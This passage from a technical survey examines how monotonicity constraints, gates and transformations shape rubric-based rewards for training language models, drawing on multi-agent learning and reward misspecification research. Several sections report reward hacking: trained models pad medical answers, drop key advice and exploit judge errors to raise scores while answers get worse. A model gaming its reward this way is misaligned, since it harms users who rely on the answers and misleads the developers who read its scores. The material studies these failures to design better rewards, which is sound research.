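where c is −1.0, −0.6, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 at levels 1 to 5. The curve never falls and the weight on readability is positive, so the reward passes every check on its signs. It also predicts new ratings perfectly, as long as readability keeps falling with detail in the same way.

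Training can break that link. A language model might learn to write answers with a detail score of 5 and a readability score of 3, which would get a reward of 0.9 but be worth only 0.1. An answer with moderate detail and a readability score of 2 would get a reward of 0.5, although it is worth 0.9.

An unconstrained fit to the same data can't determine whether annotators dislike excessive detail or poor readability, because nobody has rated a highly detailed answer that is also easy to read. If annotators dislike poor readability, the reward above is correct and the preference is monotone. With enough ratings of answers that are both highly detailed and readable, an unconstrained fit can distinguish between the two explanations. A monotone fit would still assign part of the penalty to poor readability even if excessive detail were the true cause.

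### Monotone mixing in multi-agent learning

Researchers who train teams of cooperating agents ran into a related problem. QMIX, a method from 2018, learns a score for each action an agent can take. A mixing network with non-negative weights then combines the scores of the chosen actions into a value for the whole team. Since the team value never falls when one agent's score rises, each agent can choose its own highest-scoring action without a search through all the combinations.

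A monotonicity constraint works poorly when one agent's best action depends on what the others do. *QTRAN* (Son et al., 2019) tested QMIX on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and share the payoff.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 steps of random play, QMIX valued every combination that includes A at about −8 and the others at about 0. The agents therefore avoided A and got 0 instead of 8.

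Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, use the same game to argue that the constraint causes the failure and that even perfect training wouldn't prevent it. They say the best monotone approximation assigns −12 to all five combinations with A and 0 to the rest. But that approximation has a squared error of 400, higher than the error of about 320 for the one Son and colleagues' network learned. A monotone function that ranks A first can do better still, and it picks the right actions. It assigns 8 to the best combination and −6 to all the others, for an error of 288. QMIX's failure in this game therefore probably came from training.

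The general argument still holds. If each agent has a fourth action that works like B and C, ranking A first gives an error of 518 and ranking it last gives 343, so the best monotone fit picks the wrong actions. Its squared error is lower because it describes the many mediocre combinations more accurately, even though it gets the one good combination wrong.

Rashid and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to inferior combinations, and prove that a small enough weight always recovers the best one. In the four-action game, a weight of 0.1 on everything except the best combination changes the two errors to 52 and 150, so ranking A first now gives the smaller error.

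The same remedy doesn't help with detail. Counting level 3 ten times in the equal-data example still leaves levels 3 to 5 tied, at a value of 0.8. A monotone reward has less freedom than QMIX because QMIX learns how to rank each agent's actions, while a rubric fixes in advance that level 5 is more detailed than level 3.

This kind of interaction arises in rewards for language models when two properties should match. For example, an answer's tone should be as firm as its evidence is strong. Suppose firm answers with strong evidence are worth 8, hedged answers with weak evidence are worth 0, and both mismatches are worth −12. If the reward must be monotone in firmness and in strength of evidence, the best fit gives 8 to firm answers with strong evidence and −8 to the other three kinds. When the evidence is weak, an honestly hedged answer then gets the same reward as a firm one.

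Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether multi-agent learning needs the constraint. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, they let the mixing weights take either sign. They proved, for a simplified game, that if agents mostly play their highest-scoring actions while learning, any solution that fits the payoffs but leads to the wrong choice is unstable, so learning moves away from it. If agents play uniformly at random, learning can settle on such a solution.

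The unconstrained version found the best combination in a game much like the one above, and QMIX didn't. It also outperformed QMIX in StarCraft and simulated football, but in those larger tests it had a bonus for exploring new situations and a different learning target, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap.

This self-correction requires agents to try the actions they currently favor and observe the true payoff. A reward model fit once to a fixed set of comparisons gets no such feedback.

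### Rewriting the criteria

As noted earlier, developers can sometimes remove a peak by rewording the criteria. Here they could replace "detail" with two criteria, "too little detail" and "too much detail", and require both weights to be at most zero. If the judge considers level 3 ideal, the five levels score 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 on the first and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 on the second. With equal data, the best fit is

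reward = 0.91 − 0.35 × too little − 0.41 × too much,

which gives 0.22, 0.57, 0.91, 0.51 and 0.10. This is close to the true values, and both signs are right.

Gaebler and colleagues split several criteria this way, including harshness of feedback. For sycophancy and performative independence, the grader makes one measurement of how far the model's reply shifts from its reply to a neutral prompt, and the software counts that shift as one or the other depending on its direction. Only one of the two scores can be above zero, so penalizing both makes the reward highest when the user's opinion has no effect.

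In that case the neutral reply determines where the peak is. Harshness has no such reference, so the judge has to decide how harsh the feedback on a given poem should be. Rewriting has moved that decision from the fitted reward to the judge.

If the judge gets the ideal wrong, the weights can't correct it. Suppose the judge treats level 4 as ideal instead of level 3, so the levels score 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 for too little detail and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 for too much. The best fit then peaks at level 4, which is worth 0.5, and no weights with the required signs can move the peak to level 3. An unconstrained curve on the original detail score would have found the correct peak from the ratings. Unlike the curve, though, the judge reads the prompt, so it can set a higher ideal for a tutorial than for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

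Splitting a criterion doesn't always produce two criteria with clear directions. Gaebler and colleagues replaced an item on political balance with one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. These are the two items they later left unconstrained. The new items distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither, but a weighted sum of them can't reward balance. With equal weights, an answer that scores 3 on both gets the same reward as one that scores 4 and 2.

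Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, make a stronger claim for rewriting. Their reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and they call non-negative weights "without loss of generality" because developers can reword any negative criterion as a positive one. For such sums the claim is exactly right. If g is 1 when a response meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, then

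−w × g = w × (1 − g) − w.

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. A weight of −0.4 on "contains an error" therefore gives the same ranking as a weight of 0.4 on "contains no error".

Requiring non-negative weights guarantees little by itself, because a developer could fit the weights without the constraint and then reword every criterion that got a negative weight. A reward that penalizes "admits uncertainty" would become one that rewards "does not admit uncertainty", with only positive weights and the same effect on training. The constraint excludes bad rewards only if developers commit to each criterion's wording, and therefore to which behavior it rewards, before they see the weights.

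Yes-or-no criteria can even reproduce the peak in detail:

| Criterion | Weight | Levels that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail is at least 2 | 0.4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Detail is at least 3 | 0.3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Detail is at most 3 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Detail is at most 4 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Subtracting 0.6 from each total gives the true values exactly. Level 3 meets all four criteria, so it dominates every other level. But someone had to decide which thresholds to word as "at least" and which as "at most", and that decision puts the peak at 3.

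A developer could use five criteria of the form "detail is exactly 3" and set their weights to the true values. Any pattern of values would satisfy the constraint, but the guarantee would be empty because no answer can meet one of these criteria without failing the others.

Shen and colleagues also check the direction of each criterion against examples. They discard a criterion if it favors responses from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o. This check needs no human labels, but it treats the stronger model's habits as improvements. If GPT-4o tends to write more detailed answers, a criterion that requires a detail score of at least 4 will pass.

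A check like this seems necessary when a language model writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used criteria written without reference to sample responses. The full method raised its accuracy to 73.3%. That method also breaks broad criteria into narrower ones, removes duplicates and adjusts the weights for overlap, so the check on direction accounts for only part of the gain.

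### Curves with one peak

Developers can keep the criterion as worded and replace the monotonicity constraint with a unimodal one, which requires the curve to rise until the input reaches some level and fall after that. If the calibrator's peak is at a known knot, this takes one inequality for each pair of neighboring knots, as monotonicity does, and the fit to ratings or comparisons stays convex.

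When the position of the peak is unknown, the problem is no longer convex. For probability distributions, *Nonparametric Finite Mixture Models with Possible Shape Constraints* (2021) solves this by fitting the curve once for every possible position of the peak and keeping the best fit. The detail example with equal data would need five fits.

| Assumed peak | Fitted values at levels 1 to 5 | Total squared error |
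|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.75, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.20, 0.525, 0.525, 0.525, 0.525 | 0.328 |

The last row is the monotone fit. The curves that peak in the wrong place, at 2 or 4, still fit much better, and both correctly give level 5 the lowest reward.

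Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022), in *Global Optimization Networks*, learn the position of the peak during training. They pass the input through a strictly increasing calibrator c, then through a second curve u that always peaks at zero. The reward u(c(detail)) is therefore highest where c(detail) equals zero, and training can move the peak by shifting c.

A variant lets the context set the peak. If z describes the prompt and r is any neural network, the reward is

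u((c(detail) + r(z)) / 2),

which is highest where c(detail) = −r(z). Suppose c(detail) = (detail − 3)/2. If r is −0.5 for a request for a tutorial, the peak is at level 4. If r is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, the peak is at level 2. The reward still has a single peak for every prompt, but the data determine where it is.

With several inputs, Zhao and colleagues use a lattice whose output never rises along any straight line leading away from the peak. It needs at least three grid values per input, so a single lattice over ten inputs has at least 59,049 values, compared with 1,024 for a monotone lattice with two per input. They recommend ensembles of small lattices for larger problems.

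In experiments, each model had to predict from noisy examples which input would give the highest output. Training on a reward does something close to this. The single-peaked models chose significantly better inputs than convex models and ordinary neural networks did.

A preference may have more than one peak. Readers of a news summary, for example, might want either two sentences or a full account, and dislike anything in between. *Beyond unimodal regression* (Köllmann, Ickstadt and Fried, 2016) handles such shapes by joining several single-peaked pieces. However, allowing more peaks makes it easier for the curve to fit noise.

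A weaker option is to constrain only the range where the direction is clear. A developer who is confident that detail helps up to level 3, but unsure after that, can require the curve to rise from 1 to 3 and leave it free above 3. In the example, this also gives the exact fit. But very few ratings then determine the upper end of the curve, where training is most likely to push the model.

### Testing before constraining

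Developers can test whether a preference is monotone before they impose the constraint. In the uneven example, the linear slope is positive even though the preference peaks at 3, so the slope's sign isn't a suitable test. Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*, also warns that a test based on a quadratic fit can reject monotonicity far too often when the true curve isn't quadratic.

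The thoroughness calibrator described earlier has values of 0, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 at scores from 0 to 5. It never falls, but the best quadratic fit to it peaks at a score of 4.0 and then declines. A negative weight on the squared term and a peak inside the range therefore do not prove that a preference reverses.

Chetverikov's own test assumes only that the curve is smooth. For every pair of observations, let i be the one with the lower input and j the one with the higher input. The test computes

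b = sum over pairs of (Yᵢ − Yⱼ) × Q(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where Y is the rating, X is the detail score and Q is a non-negative weight. If the true curve never falls, b is zero or negative on average. A clearly positive b is evidence of a fall.

The value of b depends heavily on the choice of Q. With 100 ratings spread as in the uneven example and equal weight on all pairs, b is about −1,152, because the many answers at levels 1 to 3 outweigh the few above. If Q counts only pairs within levels 3 to 5, b is about 102. The test therefore computes b for many versions of Q, which emphasize different parts of the range and different distances between the two inputs. It then divides each b by its standard error, takes the largest result, and uses simulation to estimate how likely a value that large is to arise by chance.

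Other tests also work locally. According to *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014), one fits straight lines to small blocks of observations, and another uses a local version of Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two quantities rise together. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) splits the fitted curve into a rising part and a falling part, and tests whether the falling part is constant. For detail, the rising part could be 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and the falling part 0, 0, 0, −0.4, −0.8, which separates the effect of too little detail from the effect of too much.

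A developer who finds a reversal also needs to know where it starts. *Multiple testing of a function's monotonicity* (2026) tests several input values separately and limits the chance of even one false rejection. A developer could use its results to find the range over which a constraint is safe.

When a reward has several criteria, a test of one criterion has to hold the others fixed, as the definition of monotonicity does. Otherwise a fall in the ratings might come from something that accompanies detail, such as poor readability. Chetverikov extends the test to rewards with several criteria.

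All of these tests need data from the region where the reward might fall. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value. With 100 ratings spread as above, the drop from level 3 to level 4 is 1.9 standard errors, and a test that corrects for multiple comparisons could easily miss it. With 1,000 ratings, the drop is 6 standard errors. If nobody has rated answers above level 3, no test can find the drop, so developers should collect some ratings of answers more detailed than the model usually writes.

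Most of the tests also assume that the curve is monotone and reject that assumption only on strong evidence, so a shortage of data favors the constraint. Chetverikov mentions a test by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that instead accepts monotonicity only if the data support it. That test is safer for criteria such as detail or warmth, where a peak is plausible and the reward is meant to match what people like.

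For candor or sycophancy, a test on the ratings shouldn't decide whether to keep the constraint. A significant fall in ratings as candor rises may only mean that annotators prefer confident answers, which is the bias the constraint is meant to exclude.

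## Whether a monotone reward can still be gamed

A monotone reward never increases when an answer gets worse on one criterion and everything else stays the same. But training changes many things at once. A language model can trade one criterion for another, neglect a quality that no criterion covers, or learn to write answers that the judge overrates. Each of these can raise the reward while the answers get worse, even if more of every criterion is always better.

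### Qualities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which true utility rises with every attribute that people care about. The reward includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.

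Their first theorem states that if optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose optimization has settled while an omitted attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly frees part of the budget and leaves the reward unchanged.
3. Spending the freed budget on an included attribute raises the reward.
4. The reward was therefore not at its maximum, so optimization could not have settled there.

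Step 3 works because the reward is strictly monotone. Monotonicity is therefore one of the theorem's assumptions and offers no protection against its conclusion.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Suppose the reward adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

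| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because raising revenue and engagement uses little of the budget while they are low. By the third row, another 0.01 points of revenue uses as much of the budget as 0.07 points of diversity. This is a bad trade, but of the two, only revenue raises the reward. By the end, the reward has risen sevenfold, but true utility is below its starting level.

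The theorem does not apply to a reward that levels off, because such a reward is only weakly monotone. If revenue and engagement added no reward above 5, going past the second row would not increase the reward. But the reward would also be the same if diversity and well-being were zero instead of 5, so optimization would not necessarily keep them at 5.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of true utility has no limit. One condition is that the attributes omitted from the reward can fall far enough. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, objects that they often can't. In Neth's example, two features share a budget and the reward includes only one, so optimization ends with a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if both features start at 3, for a utility of 6, but a gain if both start at 2. The theorem also doesn't apply to any utility function with a lower limit, although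 an incomplete reward can clearly do damage in those cases too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, optimization must then end in a worse state than it began. The start at 3 meets this condition, but the start at 2 does not. The condition seems plausible for a quality such as whether an answer suits the person asking, because a model that had lost this completely would probably be worse than the untrained one, however many other criteria it met. But the result concerns only where optimization ends, so a developer can't use it to determine how much training is safe.

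Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant, or repeatedly changing which attributes the reward includes. Neth replies that both remedies may require measuring attributes that the designer left out because they were hard to measure. He suggests a more modest remedy, which is to stop optimizing when things are visibly getting worse.

### Cheap criteria

Training can also fail to improve a model on criteria that the reward includes, because a weighted sum can give as much credit for an easy criterion as for a hard one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, a medical answer can earn the same credit for correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care as for reminding the patient to drink fluids. Judging urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, but the model can add the reminder to almost any answer.

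This incentive can be measured before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They compared the usual weighted sum with two rewards that group the criteria into all-or-nothing units. One keeps the criteria's wording, while the other, ProRubric, rewrites each unit as a short description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the unit's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

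| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Units, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changes the reward about as little as a paraphrase does, so an answer that drops the advice and names one more item scores much higher than the original. The medical rubrics have positive weights, and none of these edits reveals a wrong sign. The judge credits the named item under some criterion, and no criterion forbids the needless test.

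Units change the incentive because a criterion earns reward only when all the others in its unit are also met. Suppose a unit contains the decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two easy criteria, each of which it meets 90% of the time. Assume the three outcomes are independent. If the model gets the decision right 10 percentage points more often, the chance of completing the unit rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 points. The same improvement on an easy criterion adds only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8 points. If the three criteria were instead summed with equal weights, either improvement would add 3.3% of the unit's weight on average.

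The training results follow the same pattern. The earlier comparison was between the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and the one trained on the weighted sum. The table below adds models trained on other rewards. The rubric score is the HealthBench score. The "suitability criterion" is that the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the user.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score | Average length (characters) |
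|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Units, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, suitability criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, suitability criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, moderate drift penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

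With the weighted sum, most of the damage came early. In a repeat of the runs, the score on physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Two other language models, judging without a rubric, chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided.

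ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and its rubric score was higher too. It did not recover the rest because the reward is still a sum over units, so extra material for another unit still raises the reward. Adding the suitability criterion also helped, as one would expect if the original rubric had omitted suitability. However, the criterion's scores were unreliable. A second model checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion and considered 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

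A strong penalty for drifting from the original model preserved the score on physicians' criteria mostly by preventing the model from learning. ProRubric with a moderate penalty was a better compromise. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored only 27.9 on those criteria.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned the scores in the table. It agreed with physicians on such criteria slightly less than the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The damage also depends on the task. On a separate set of general criteria, training on the weighted sum made answers worse in medicine, science and dialogue but better in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

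### Gates

A gate withholds credit for optional criteria until a response meets the essential ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score below 1. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of all the scores, with non-negative weights.

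The gated reward is monotone, even though raising a score can increase the number of partly met criteria, and too many of those close the gate. Raising an essential score from 0.4 to 0.6 does this, but the gate was already closed at 0.4, so the reward doesn't fall. Once the gate is open, a higher score can't close it, because it can't make a criterion fail or turn a fully met criterion into a partly met one. The weighted sum never falls as scores rise, and it is never negative, so opening the gate can't lower the reward. With negative weights, the reward might not be monotone, since opening the gate could take it from 0 to −0.2.

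Yu and colleagues also rescale each criterion's scores within the group of responses to one prompt. If three responses score 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, all above a set threshold, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This preserves the order within the group, so a dominated response still can't get a higher reward than the one that dominates it. But the same response can get a different reward in another group.

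No weighted sum can express a gate, in which meeting an optional criterion raises the reward only if the response also meets an essential one. A weighted sum adds the optional criterion's weight whether or not the response meets the essential one, and that weight can't be both zero and positive. A lattice can express the gate with corner values of 0 for responses that miss the essential criterion, 0.6 for those that meet only the essential criterion, and 1 for those that meet both.

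A developer can approximate a gate by giving the essential criterion more weight than all the optional ones combined. If each criterion is scored yes or no, every response that meets the essential criterion then ranks above every response that doesn't. But among responses that miss it, meeting more optional criteria still raises the score. If a model misses the essential criterion in most of its early responses, training will mainly teach it to meet the optional ones.

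A gate has the opposite problem, because responses that all fail it get the same reward and so provide no training signal. In the medical experiment, a version of ProRubric that merged all the criteria into a single unit gave identical rewards to every response in about two-thirds of the groups. Its rubric score was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the version with several units.

Yu and colleagues' full method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training that rewarded only checkable answers. The method also changed how the model's responses were scored, so the gain may not come from the gate.

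### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence means little if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce such credit gradually instead of using a strict gate. Their method, GEAR, starts from a map of which criteria depend on which. If p is the judge's score for a criterion and Q is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, the adjusted score is

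q = p × (Q + (1 − Q) × λ).

λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when the other criterion fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on evidence, with factual accuracy as a strong prerequisite. The evidence score falls to 0.83 if the accuracy score is 0.9, and to 0.25 if it is 0.1.

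| Method of combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B, average of three benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than the plain sum here. Lv and colleagues call them brittle when the judge is noisy, since one criterion wrongly marked "not met" removes all the credit that depends on it. But grouped units did better than a sum in the medical experiment, so the effect of a strict rule probably depends on which criteria it covers and how reliably the judge scores them.

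When all the weights are positive, GEAR's reward is monotone, because a higher score on one criterion raises that criterion's credit and never lowers the credit of criteria that depend on it. Penalties can break monotonicity. Suppose giving medical advice earns 0.3, and giving it without a warning about uncertainty incurs a penalty of 0.5. A response that gives advice without a warning gets −0.2, while a response with neither gets 0, so meeting the advice criterion lowers the reward. The developers may well want this, because bad advice can be worse than none, but then they can't also require the reward to be monotone in giving advice. They could instead treat giving advice as a free input with no credit of its own.

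### Concave transformations

Another way to keep a high score on one criterion from making up for a very low score on another is to bend each score before adding. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics that is steep below a threshold and flattens above it. In their main experiment they applied it only to the reward for harmlessness, r, with the threshold at zero:

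f(r) = 2r if r ≤ 0, and f(r) = ln(1 + r) if r > 0.

The slope is 2 for values below zero and close to 1 just above zero, and it decreases from there. It is always positive, so the total reward stays monotone.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Plain sum | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −2 | 5 | 3 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.69 + 2 = 2.69 |

The plain sum gives these two responses the same score, while the transformed sum gives B a clearly higher one. In tests with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, a model trained on the transformed reward was less harmful than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties, and more helpful in 52%. The gain in safety therefore did not reduce helpfulness.

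A concave curve, unlike a gate, sets no limit. If response A had a helpfulness score of 7, it would win again, with 3 to B's 2.69. The curve also doesn't account for qualities the reward omits. Because it never stops rising, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies. Replacing revenue and engagement with ln(1 + revenue) and ln(1 + engagement) in their example leads to the same end point, with diversity and well-being at zero.

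### When the judge's score is wrong

All of these guarantees concern the judge's scores, and a judge can give the better response the lower score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* offers a useful way to separate the possible errors. It writes the score on each criterion as

score = baseline + gain × (1 if the response truly meets the criterion, otherwise 0) + error.

A criterion's gain is how much higher, on average, the judge scores responses that meet it than responses that don't. If one response truly dominates another and all gains and weights are positive, only the error term can make the worse response score higher. If each response meets some criteria that the other misses, unequal gains can also cause mistakes. With gains of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 and equal weights, a response that meets only the third criterion beats one that meets only the first two.

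With Mistral-7B as the judge, the reward correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs when the unequal gains favored the response that met more criteria, but only 86.4% when they favored the other response. The researchers used the true answers to equalize the gains, but this lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the error. Limiting how far the scores on any one criterion can differ worked better. This keeps the reward monotone because clipping a score never reverses an order, though it can create ties.

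Some errors come from the way a judge handles numbers. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score the same responses with the usual numbering, where 5 might mean excellent, and with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant excellent. The description of each level stayed the same. They converted the reversed scores back and checked how often they exactly matched the originals. For comparison, they also had each judge repeat its scoring with the numbering unchanged. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, exact agreement was more than two percentage points lower with reversed numbering than with simple repetition.

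Gemma 4 31B gave summaries the same scores 97.7% of the time when it repeated the task, but only 80.8% of the time when the numbers were reversed. Checking a judge's consistency by repeating the task would therefore miss the problem. Exact agreement may exaggerate the effect on training, because a shift that affects every response equally doesn't change their order. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result less dependent on either direction without reducing agreement with people, but the errors don't necessarily cancel.

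Other errors are random. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide five times whether each response met each criterion. On medical questions, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of passing a response that meets a criterion and a 40% chance of passing one that doesn't. With one verdict each, the better response scores higher 42% of the time, lower 12% of the time, and ties otherwise. With five verdicts averaged, it scores higher 75% of the time but still scores lower 9% of the time.

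Yin and colleagues therefore also drop a criterion from the reward for a prompt when its scores seem to reflect noise more than real differences between responses. The reward is then only weakly monotone in that criterion. Developers can exempt criteria they always want to keep. On medical questions, dropping noisy criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2 with averaging alone to 49.7. Making the judge deterministic is not a good substitute, because it made verdicts more stable but reduced agreement with experts by more than 15%.

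Random errors partly average out over a long training run, but a model can learn to exploit errors that depend on how an answer is written. Compositional preference models resisted this well under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning on the medical rubrics was a harder test. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After training, this share was 44% to 46%.

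Yu and colleagues make such errors less likely for criteria with a checkable answer. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. Criteria such as clarity have no correct value, so they still depend on a judge.
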